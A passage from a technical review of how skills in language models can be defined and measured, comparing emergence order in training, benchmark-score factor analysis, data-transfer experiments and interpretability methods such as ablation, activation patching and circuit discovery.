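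Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between these orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to came first, followed by changing the case of letters, then word forms such as plurals, then translation. Multistep problems came near the end. Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models, had a correlation of 0.87 even though Amber trained mainly on ordinary text and Crystal's data were oriented towards code. The order evidently doesn't depend much on the exact data mixture.

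Part of the agreement may come from scoring, because Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned into one group at the end of its order, so tasks too hard for both models count as agreement. The agreement also depends on a fixed threshold. With thresholds relative to each model's best score, the average correlation was only about 0.5, and for one pair it was 0.08. They argue that the fixed threshold is better because a model whose best score is poor can reach half of it without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but it means the regularity covers only when models become competent, not the whole course of learning.

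Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a composite task without testing the model on it during training. They averaged the model's internal activations over prompts it answered correctly, found other tasks with similar averages, and combined those tasks' curves. The predictions had an R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points. The curves of composite tasks therefore share something that isn't in the curves of their parts.

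### Why a stable order doesn't show dependence

A stable order doesn't show that the early skills help models learn the later ones, because the order could be just as stable if no skill helped with any other. If models learn common skills first, as Michaud and colleagues proposed, then every model would learn to copy before it learned the currencies of different countries, because repeated words appear in almost every document and currencies come up rarely. That order wouldn't imply that a model needs to copy well in order to know that Japan uses the yen.

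The order of emergence is hard to interpret even for composite tasks, whose parts are known, because a composite task is harder by construction. Suppose a model gets each of two parts right 85% of the time, with independent errors. It then gets both right only 72% of the time, so both parts have passed the 80% threshold but the composite hasn't. The composite would emerge later even if practice on the parts did nothing to speed it up.

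Task design can also make a composite emerge before its parts, which may be what happened with the three first-letter composites that emerged before both of theirs. The separate first-letter task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so the separate task may be harder. Ties also weaken the evidence, because the checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart and a composite that emerged at the same checkpoint as its parts counted as following the expected order.

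### Formal derivations before language

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of web text. A formal derivation is a proof in symbols in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, "Q" follows from "P implies Q" and "P". In this first stage, the model had to predict the next line of a derivation. Before moving to web text, they replaced the parts of the model tied to the symbolic vocabulary and kept its inner layers.

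To track its abilities, they used 17 tasks from Liu and colleagues' collection and compared four ways of starting.

| First stage | Average accuracy after web text |
|---|---|
| Formal derivations | 87.4% |
| Nested brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Algorithms such as sorting | 76.8% |

The model trained first on derivations had the highest accuracy, with the clearest gains in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. The advantage from this short first stage remained after a hundred billion tokens of ordinary text. Perplexity on web text was only 1% lower than without the first stage, so most of the difference would not have shown up in the loss alone.

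Cheng and colleagues report that the model reached 80% accuracy 36 billion tokens sooner than the one without a first stage. This gap may partly reflect noise, because one of the two models finished at 77.3%, so its score must have passed 80% and then fallen. The study also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage reached 80%, which would have excluded any task on which only the ordinary model did.

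The result also doesn't show that the derivations had to come first, because no baseline mixed them into the web text or placed them at the end. Bengio and colleagues' experiment with shapes did include a mixed control. Comparing the three symbolic stages does show that the kind of symbolic data matters, because the stages were about the same length.

### Experiments that would show dependence

To show that a later skill Y depends on an earlier skill X, researchers have to alter the training and see whether Y changes. Liu and colleagues only analysed existing checkpoints. The table lists four interventions that would distinguish cases where Y depends on X from cases where X just regularly appears first.

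| Change to training | If Y depends on X | If X is only easier or more common |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data for X with unrelated text | Y comes later or never | Y comes at the usual time |
| Move the data for X earlier | X and Y both come earlier | Only X comes earlier |
| Make data for X rare and data for Y common | Y still waits for X | Y can come before X |
| Remove X from a partly trained model and train on without its data | Y stalls | Y develops as usual |

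Replacing the data for X is the most direct test, but it needs a control run that replaces the same amount of other data. Otherwise a delay in Y might come from losing useful text of any kind. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, which shows that a subject can be filtered out of pre-training. Copying would be much harder to filter out, because almost every document contains repeated words. Skills that researchers add themselves, with synthetic data that appears nowhere else, would make a cleaner test.

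Even a clear delay would not prove that Y is impossible without X. On LEGO, for example, the model learned skill 3 faster with separate examples of skills 1 and 2, but it could also learn skill 3 without them.

Testing whether X must come first requires a different comparison, of at least three runs on the same examples: one with X at the start, one with X at the end, and one with X mixed in throughout. If X helps equally in all three, the benefit comes from having the data at all, but if it helps most at the start, order matters too. Each run would need to be repeated with several shuffles, and the effect of earlier batches on the optimiser's state would have to fade before the final measurement, for instance during a shared last stage of ordinary text.

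## Comparison with skills inferred from benchmark scores

Experiments that remove or move training data require control over the training run. Another line of research instead studies many finished models and infers abilities from how their benchmark scores vary together. Such an ability is called a latent capability factor, where "latent" means that researchers can't observe it directly and must infer it from its supposed effects on the scores.

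### From a table of scores to factors

Inferring skills from benchmark scores starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. This made-up example has four models and three benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Code | Reading | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 60% | −1.12 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 50% | −1.90 |
| C | 60% | 70% | 60% | 1.12 |
| D | 70% | 60% | 70% | 1.90 |

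Models that do well in maths also tend to do well in code, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two scores. Reading scores have a correlation of 0.67 with each.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a few numbers per model that summarise the whole row. It usually starts by putting the benchmarks on a common scale, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most across models. Here the weights are 0.59 for maths, 0.59 for code and 0.55 for reading, so the first component is close to a plain average. It accounts for 81% of the variance. The second component contrasts reading with the other two tests and accounts for 12%. In general,

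xᵢₘ ≈ Σₖ γᵢₖSₖₘ

where xᵢₘ is the score of model m on benchmark i, Sₖₘ is the model's value on component k, and γᵢₖ is the weight of benchmark i in that component.

Factor analysis adds a term for anything specific to one benchmark, including noise:

xᵢₘ = Σₖ λᵢₖfₖₘ + eᵢₘ

The number λᵢₖ is the loading of benchmark i on factor k. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.75 reproduce all three correlations in the example. The factor then accounts for 72% of the variance. The rest is specific to individual tests, and includes 44% of the variance in reading. Three loadings can usually match three positive correlations exactly, so the perfect fit is not evidence that the models have one general ability.

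With two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit the scores equally well. Researchers normally choose the set in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, then name each factor based on the benchmarks that load mainly on it.

### How many factors there are

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance.

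The factor model fitted poorly, as they acknowledged. Its CFI, a standard index of fit, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis gave similar factors, but it used the same 29 language models. The reasoning factor looks especially fragile. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. Those two models account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the scores, so the factor may mostly describe what was unusual about them.

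The language modelling factor is relevant to skills defined by training because it consists mainly of next-token prediction tests, which are the same kind of measure as validation loss. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero. Instruction tuning, fine-tuning on instructions and answers, was associated with lower language modelling scores (−0.50) and higher reasoning scores (0.44). A skills graph built from losses could therefore miss changes in how well a model answers questions, at least when the models differ in their fine-tuning.

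*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a larger and more uniform sample of 77 models from 21 families, none of them instruction-tuned. On eight benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The paper interpreted the first component as general capability, the second as reasoning in mathematics and code, and the third as programming.

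Within each family of models, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict results on harder tasks, with the formula

σ⁻¹(Eₘ) ≈ Σₖ βₖSₖₘ + α

where Eₘ is the model's error rate on the new task and σ⁻¹ is the log-odds function, which stretches rates between 0 and 1 onto an unlimited scale. A formula fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on tasks that take many steps.

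With more recent models, a single factor can explain most of the variance in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated each model's ability from its answers to individual questions, and found high correlations between most of ten pre-training benchmarks. The correlation between estimated abilities on the easy and hard versions of ARC, a science test, was 0.99.

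Scores on other sets of tasks correlate less consistently. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared scores on commonsense benchmarks with scores on tasks that should need common sense, such as recognising that a person holds a false belief. Only a few of the tasks had consistent positive correlations with the benchmarks. For implicature, which is what a speaker implies without stating it, several correlations were negative. Adding models or tests can change the number of factors inferred from the scores.

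### Model size and familiarity with the test

A large first factor may reflect little more than model size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this has happened both in factor analysis and in Ruan and colleagues' approach. Psychologists' factor models have no term for size, which makes sense for people but not for language models, whose scores depend heavily on their number of parameters.

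Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results, this approach removed the dominant factor that seemed to reflect size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the principal components approach.

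The smaller factors may instead come from differences in how much each model was trained for each test. To test this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning them on that benchmark's training data before testing them. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average tau across pairs of benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs. After fine-tuning, one component accounted for 86% of the variance in scores.

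*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result with much less training data. Training each model on one example and then applying reinforcement learning to the benchmark's own questions brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, the smaller factors partly reflect which kinds of data developers used, which would make them more relevant to someone choosing data than the large general factor. But a developer still couldn't infer transfer from them. Two benchmarks can load on the same small factor because the same developers prepared for both, even if preparing for one doesn't improve scores on the other.

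### Arranging factors in a hierarchy

Ordinary factor analysis gives no arrows between factors. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to recover some from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. They assumed that each capability depends on earlier ones plus an independent source of its own:

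z₁ = source₁
z₂ = w₂₁z₁ + source₂
z₃ = w₃₁z₁ + w₃₂z₂ + source₃

The benchmark scores are weighted sums of z₁, z₂ and z₃.

Many such systems would fit the scores of a single group of models. Jin and colleagues therefore grouped the models by base model. They assumed that the capabilities relate to the benchmarks in the same way in every group, but that the strengths of the arrows can differ between groups. Their method has three steps.

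1. In each group, use independent component analysis to split the scores into sources that vary independently.
2. Try every way of ordering the sources, and for each one look for a single set of capabilities that fits all the groups.
3. Keep the ordering that leaves the least dependence between the sources.

The best result put general problem-solving first, then instruction following, then mathematics. It covered models built on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues left out a fifth group, built on Qwen2-7B, because the fit was better without it. They warn that the conclusions apply only to the other four base models.

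The method assumes that the arrows contain no loops, so it could not have found two capabilities that help each other, as two of the skills did in the tree version of LEGO. It also determines each capability only up to a mixture with the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues chose the mixtures that best matched a single benchmark, so the "mathematics" capability is almost identical to the score on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

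They then tested one arrow by training. They fine-tuned base models on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and checked whether mathematics improved.

| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH Level 5 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

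This is the single-slice procedure from the skills graph, with accuracy instead of loss. Jin and colleagues consider the improvement in mathematics substantial, but the table gives only modest support for the arrow from instruction following to mathematics in the two Qwen models. It gives none in Llama-3-8B, even though that model improved more at following instructions than either Qwen model. Gemma was not one of the four base models, so its result is not evidence against the hierarchy. Jin and colleagues also point to larger gains in publicly released instruction-tuned versions, but these are weaker evidence because their developers may have trained them on mathematics too.

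The experiment also doesn't establish the direction of the arrow between instruction following and mathematics. Establishing it would require a second run that fine-tunes on mathematics and tests instruction following. Jin and colleagues explain that training on mathematics alone is hard to do cleanly because it often damages other abilities.

### What a link means under each definition

The two definitions use different kinds of variation, and most of their other differences follow from that.

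| | Latent capability factors | Transfer between data slices |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Models, which differ in size, design and data all at once | Training data, with the same starting model |
| What a link means | Two scores rise and fall together across models | Training on one slice helps the model learn another |
| Direction | None without further assumptions | Can differ between i to j and j to i |
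| What a link is good for | Predicting missing scores, cutting redundant tests, choosing a model | Choosing training data |

Two benchmark scores can be perfectly correlated across models even when training on one skill does not improve the other. Suppose developers train three models on the same data, and the models differ only in size. The model with 1 billion parameters scores 20% on chess and 30% on Finnish grammar, the one with 10 billion scores 40% and 50%, and the one with 100 billion scores 60% and 70%. The correlation is 1, so a single factor explains both scores perfectly. But if a researcher trains a copy of the middle model on more chess games, its chess score rises while its Finnish score stays at 50%. Training on more Finnish text doesn't improve chess either, so the skills graph has no edges.

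Two tests can also load on separate factors even when training on data for one improves scores on the other. Suppose every developer trains on the same Python text. Models score 70% on a Python test if the developer taught them its answer format and 40% otherwise. On logic puzzles, small models score 30% and large ones 60%. If both sizes are equally likely to know the format, the correlation between the two tests is zero and they load on separate factors. But training on more Python text might raise a small model's puzzle score from 30% to 45%. Comparing the existing models could not show this, because they all trained on the same amount of Python.

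A similar effect probably explains the weak correlation between language modelling and reasoning in Burnell and colleagues' data. Models get much of their reasoning ability from next-token training on ordinary text, so that training must transfer strongly to reasoning. But all 29 models had a lot of this training, and they differed more visibly in size and instruction tuning.

Factor analysis is good at predicting benchmark scores. It needs no new training runs, and because it uses only scores, it also works for models whose weights and data are secret. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses correlations between tasks to fill in unmeasured benchmark scores, which can save a lot of testing. Estimating these correlations still requires scores from enough models. In one test, a standard method relied on a task for which it had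 only two earlier scores. A new model's score on that task was 15 standard deviations above the mean of those two, and the method's error on the whole batch rose to 1.41 standard deviations.

A transfer measurement is better evidence about what training will do than factors inferred from benchmark scores, because the researcher changes the data and observes the result. It requires much more compute, and its result is specific to one model, one stage of training and one budget. Factors are also limited in scope, as Jin and colleagues' hierarchy shows by not extending to other base models.

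### Both measurements on the same tasks

Coding provides a fairly direct comparison. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) define general coding capability as a latent factor that explains why scores on different programming tasks are positively correlated. They tested whether training on one task improves others. Three of their tasks came from Django, a Python framework for building websites: writing a missing function from its description, completing a half-written one, and repairing a broken one. The fourth, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming problems.

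The table shows changes in percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder. The first row compares the 32-billion-parameter version with the 7-billion one, and the other rows show the effect of fine-tuning the larger version on one task.

| Change | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +11.2 | +9.2 | +29.6 | +13.0 |
| Train on writing | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
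| Train on completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Train on repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |

Increasing model size raised all four scores, the pattern that produces a general factor. Fine-tuning on one task mostly lowered scores on the others. Across both model sizes, 13 of the 18 effects on other tasks were negative and 5 were positive. Seven public models that other developers had fine-tuned to resolve software issues showed much the same pattern. Their scores on SWE-bench, the best-known test of that ability, rose by 13 to 33 points, but their scores on the other four tests fell in 18 of 28 comparisons.

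The links were also asymmetric, which correlations would not have shown. Training on repair improved writing by 5.0 and 2.8 points in the two model sizes, while training on writing made repair worse by 4.5 and 2.0 points. These effects are small (2.8 points is ten of the 359 test problems), and each result comes from a single run.

Shibaev and colleagues' results show that a developer can't expect to raise every score by training on one of the tasks. They don't refute the general factor, which describes how models differ from one another, and they don't show that the skills graph is empty. Training on one task alone can make a model drift towards that task's format. This clearly happened to the smaller model, whose writing score fell by 33 points after training on completion. Training on two tasks together, as the pairwise procedure requires, might have shown some benefit.

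In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) also correlated benchmark scores, but across models trained on different data mixtures. They used nine mixtures at each of two model sizes, 240 million and 1 billion parameters, and calculated the correlations separately for each size so that size could not be a common cause. For seven commonsense benchmarks, the average correlation was negative at both sizes, so a mixture that improved one of them tended to make the others slightly worse. The four science benchmarks had positive average correlations, 0.24 for the smaller models and 0.50 for the larger ones.

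Fan and colleagues describe the negative correlations as competition, but nine mixtures are too few to say much about a single pair of benchmarks. A correlation would have to reach about ±0.67 to be statistically significant, and WinoGrande, the benchmark they single out in the commonsense group, had an average correlation of only −0.18 with the others. Small models also do little better than guessing on some of these tests, which would push the correlations towards zero. The firmer conclusion is that the strong positive correlations between benchmarks largely disappear when model size is fixed and only the data changes. Correlations across mixtures still don't identify which data source caused a change, because each mixture altered several sources at once. Regression methods such as Olmix use the same kind of experiment but estimate a separate effect for each source.

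### Choosing data from correlations

Correlations across existing models can still help to choose training data. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) selected data without training any models to make the selection. They computed the loss of 90 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on text from tens of thousands of websites, then looked for websites where models with lower loss tended to have higher benchmark scores.

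Let yₖ be the benchmark error of model k and xₖⱼ its loss on website j. The score for the website is

γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rank of xₖⱼ − rank of xₗⱼ)

summed over pairs of models k and l. For each pair, the method takes the model with the higher benchmark error and adds the number of places by which its loss ranks above the other model's. Suppose three models have errors of 20%, 40% and 60%. If their losses on a website rank 1, 2 and 3, the website scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, counting each pair once. If the losses rank 2, 1 and 3, it scores −1 + 1 + 2 = 2. Ranks keep one model with an extreme loss from dominating the result.

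The method takes all the text from the highest-scoring website, then the next, until it has enough tokens. Thrush and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like the selected ones, which let them choose individual pages from a larger pool.

They tested the selected data by training new models with 160 million parameters on it. These models did better on all eight benchmarks than models trained on data from DSIR, a method that selects text with word patterns similar to the target's. They also matched models trained with the best filter from a large earlier comparison, a filter its developers had designed by hand. Later preregistered tests used models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and targeted an average over 22 benchmarks. The method beat the hand-designed filter when choosing from a lightly processed pool of text, and the two were close when the pool was already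 heavily filtered. The method's advantage grew with model size.

The perfect correlation in the chess and Finnish example was useless for choosing data. This method succeeds because Thrush and colleagues correlate benchmark scores with the loss on text that a developer can train on. They assume that benchmark error rises with some weighted sum of the losses on different websites, with no negative weights. If a developer samples the websites in proportion to those weights, the training loss is that same weighted sum, so lowering the training loss lowers the benchmark error. The method needs training on a website's text to lower the loss on that text, which is almost always true, but it needs no estimate of how training on one website affects the loss on another.

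The assumption about benchmark error is more doubtful, because it comes from comparing finished models. Larger models have lower losses on nearly all text and also make fewer errors, so most websites will look useful to some extent, and the method has to rely on differences between websites. It could also overlook text like the Python in the earlier example, where training would help but existing models don't differ in the relevant way. The new training runs show that the selection works as a whole, but not that each chosen website contributed.

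Unlike factor analysis, which needs only benchmark scores, the method needs each model's loss on specific texts. Researchers can compute this loss for models with public weights but usually not for closed ones.

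## Comparison with skills located inside the model

Losses and benchmark scores describe a model from the outside. A researcher with access to the weights can also look for the parts of the network that carry out a behaviour, called mechanistic components, by changing parts and observing what goes wrong. If skills are defined by these components, two skills are related when they share one. The evidence so far suggests that sharing a component is a poor guide to whether two skills help each other in training.

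### Tying a component to a behaviour

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons that works on each token separately. The numbers these parts output for a given text are called their activations.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches a part off, for example by fixing its activations at their average value. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes ablating heads in GPT-2 small that support induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B with C. Ablating the five heads already known to support induction removed 60.8% of the model's benefit from the repetition. Ablating a group of 30 heads removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random groups. The extra heads had almost no effect individually, so testing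 one head at a time would have missed them.

Activation patching gives more specific information. For example, a researcher can run the model on "44 + 22 =" but replace one component's activation with the one it had on "44 − 22 =". If the answer shifts from 66 towards 22, that component helps determine which operation the model performs.

Patching every component takes one run for each, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching:

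effect ≈ (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × slope

The slope is how much the model's preference for the right answer rises per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and the slope is 0.4, patching in the second value would lower the preference by about 0.6. One run on each prompt and one gradient calculation give this estimate for every component at once.

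Circuit discovery ranks components, or the connections between them, by their effects and keeps the highest. The result is a circuit, a part of the network that should be able to perform the task without the rest. To check this, the researcher patches everything outside the circuit and computes its faithfulness:

F = (score with the circuit − score on the second prompt) / (score on the first prompt − score on the second prompt)

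If the model's preference for the right answer is 4 on the first prompt, −2 on the second, and 3.1 with only the circuit left unpatched, the faithfulness F is 5.1/6, or 0.85. Researchers choose where the circuit ends. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tried the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, and the smallest set with a faithfulness above 0.85.

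One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They can then ablate or patch these features instead of neurons.

Grafting works on weights instead of activations. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used it to locate what a model had gained from fine-tuning. They copied a few fine-tuned parameters into the original model:

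θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_original

Here γ is 1 for each parameter they copied and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. They used gradient descent to search for a small set of parameters that kept the task loss low. In RoBERTa-base, copying fewer than 8,500 parameters, or 0.01% of the total, preserved over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task in the larger of two training settings.

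That figure slightly overstates how much of the skill the graft contains. On QNLI, a yes-or-no test of whether a text answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the graft kept 91% of the improvement over guessing. When the researchers fine-tuned on one task with the AdamW optimiser, no small graft worked well unless they added a penalty for moving parameters away from their original values.

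### Whether tasks that help each other share components

Overlap between circuits is hard to interpret because even one task can produce several circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task had an average overlap of 0.30 to 0.66, measured as the fraction of connections in either circuit that appear in both. For two variants whose circuits had an overlap of 0.46, one variant's circuit had a faithfulness of 39% on the other variant, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit.

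Circuits that look different can also perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that connections found on inputs from one frequency band worked at 81% to 97% efficiency on other bands. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may account for much of the model's performance on several tasks, in which case low overlap between circuits doesn't mean the tasks are independent.

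Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found strong evidence that two tasks that look unrelated share attention heads. In the first task, GPT-2 Medium has to identify Matthew as the recipient when Matthew and Robert are together and Robert gives away a ring. In the second, it has to give the colour of one of three objects in a list. The circuit for the first task had 29 heads and the circuit for the second had 28, with 25 in common. Two random sets of those sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two.

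The heads that suppress the repeated name in the name circuit were also active on the colour task, but they didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This shows that the two tasks can use the same components. But the researchers did not train the model on either task, so the result doesn't show whether name examples would help a model learn the colour task.

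Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the components behind a gain in entity tracking after Llama-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 82% on a task where the model reads what each of seven boxes contains, then names the object in a given box. In the original model, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that reached the full 66% with every other head ablated. The same heads reached 73% and 72% in two arithmetic-tuned models.

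Prakash and colleagues report that the original circuit restores at least 88% of the tuned models' performance, but a circuit that stayed at 66% accuracy would have restored 80%. The original heads improved by 6 or 7 points, while the whole model improved by 16. New circuits found in the tuned models had 175 heads and included most of the original ones. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened the existing mechanism and also added to it. They located a circuit for entity tracking but not one for arithmetic, so they did not show that the two tasks share components.

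Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafts for different tasks after fine-tuning one model on eight datasets together. The grafts barely overlapped, though similar tasks shared slightly more parameters. Copying one task's parameters sometimes helped with a similar task, in some cases in only one direction. Parameters for MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, helped with QQP, a similar test on pairs of questions, but QQP's parameters did not help with MRPC. This asymmetry resembles a directed edge in a skills graph, but the model had already trained on all eight datasets, so the result doesn't measure how training on one affects another.

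Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compare overlap with transfer most directly, in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating English into French. Fine-tuning on one dataset improved performance on the other dataset of the same type in 23 of 24 cases. Fine-tuning on a different type of task generally worsened performance.

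Overlap did not reliably distinguish these cases. In Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on film reviews raised the score on Yelp reviews by 89%, although the two tasks shared only 8% of their top 400 connections. Fine-tuning on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, changed the Yelp score by 2%, even though SQuAD and Yelp shared 47% of those connections. Li and colleagues report that, for different types of task, more overlap went with more damage to performance. But if the changes in their table are all drops, as they imply, the correlation between overlap and damage for Llama-2-7B is about −0.3.

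They then froze the components that two tasks shared while fine-tuning on the first. In all nine combinations they tried, performance on the second was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. This experiment intervenes on a link between tasks during training, although the link is harmful. The result needs a comparison with freezing the same number of random components, because freezing any part of a network limits how much training can change it. Random choices had a large effect in another of their tests, where corrupting 400 random connections cut performance by 44% to 67%, compared with 79% to 86% for the top 400.

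### Three-digit addition under both definitions

In three-digit addition, the slices are digit positions. Suppose a model works column by column, with one component that adds the digits in a column and another that detects carries.

Ablating the carry detector would leave 106 + 071 unaffected, because that sum has no carries. In 606 + 879, the ones digit would still be 5, but the tens digit would be 7 instead of 8. With random digits, 45% of sums have a carry into the tens column, so the ablation would cause errors in nearly half the tens-digit slice and none of the ones-digit slice. Ablating the part that adds the ones column would cause errors in both slices, since carries into the tens column start there. That shared part could explain why practice on the tens digit helps a model learn the ones digit.

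Some evidence suggests that addition divides this way. Kangaslahti and colleagues found a direction in parameter space associated with carrying in every column. But they identified it from changes in loss and did not ablate it, so it isn't yet a component in the mechanistic sense.

Larger models may not do arithmetic column by column. Kisako and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models instead use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons behind such heuristics across arithmetic problems presented as symbols, code and word problems. The highest-ranked neurons formed a small core used in all three formats, while lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format.

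Kisako and colleagues also found that the circuit depended more on the task than on the notation. The model used a similar circuit to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 whether the expression was in digits or words, but a different circuit to write the expression out in words without calculating it. A slice that contained every prompt with the expression 2 * 1 + 3 would therefore mix tasks that the model handles differently.

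Sharing a circuit between notations seems to matter for performance. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. The table shows each format's median accuracy and the average overlap between its top 1% of neurons and the top 1% for digits.

| Format | Accuracy | Overlap with digits |
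|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58). Model size could explain part of this, but not the differences within one model. In 12 of the 13 models, the model used the circuit for digits significantly more on the English sums it got right than on those it got wrong. When a model barely used that circuit, it almost always got the answer wrong, but using it did not guarantee a right answer.

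These results concern finished models. They suggest that the ability to add in digits carries over to words when the model uses the same neurons for both, but they don't show that training on more sums in digits would improve sums in words.

### The same loss from different components

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 31, 20 + 15 gives 4. Small networks trained on this task represent each number as an angle and add the angles, rather than adding column by column. In the simplest version, 20/31 of a turn plus 15/31 of a turn ends at the same place as 4/31 of a turn.

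In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) showed that this method can take up very different numbers of neurons. They trained pairs of networks on the same data from the same starting parameters. They trained one network in the ordinary way with Adam, and for the other they rescaled the gradients so that every first-layer neuron received a learning signal of the same size.

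| | Ordinary training | Equal learning signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The two kinds of network had training losses within a few percent of each other. But when the researchers trained both kinds on subtraction, the ones with concentrated circuits learned it about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had done little for addition. How much addition helped with subtraction therefore depended on spare neurons as well as on what the networks had already learned. Looking only for neurons that both skills use would miss part of the reason one helps with the other.

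The two kinds of network would also have different skills graphs, even though they had the same data, nearly the same training loss and the same method of adding. These were small networks trained on an artificial task, and the effect may be smaller in a language model.

Even when two tasks share components, the shared part may have little to do with the skill a researcher has in mind. Copying the QNLI graft into the original model helped with QQP. Panigrahi and colleagues think this is because both tasks have questions in their inputs. In a skills graph, this link would look the same as one based on a shared method of reasoning. A developer who only wants to improve QQP might not care, but the link could disappear if someone rewrote the QNLI examples as statements.

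### Predicting, inspecting and editing

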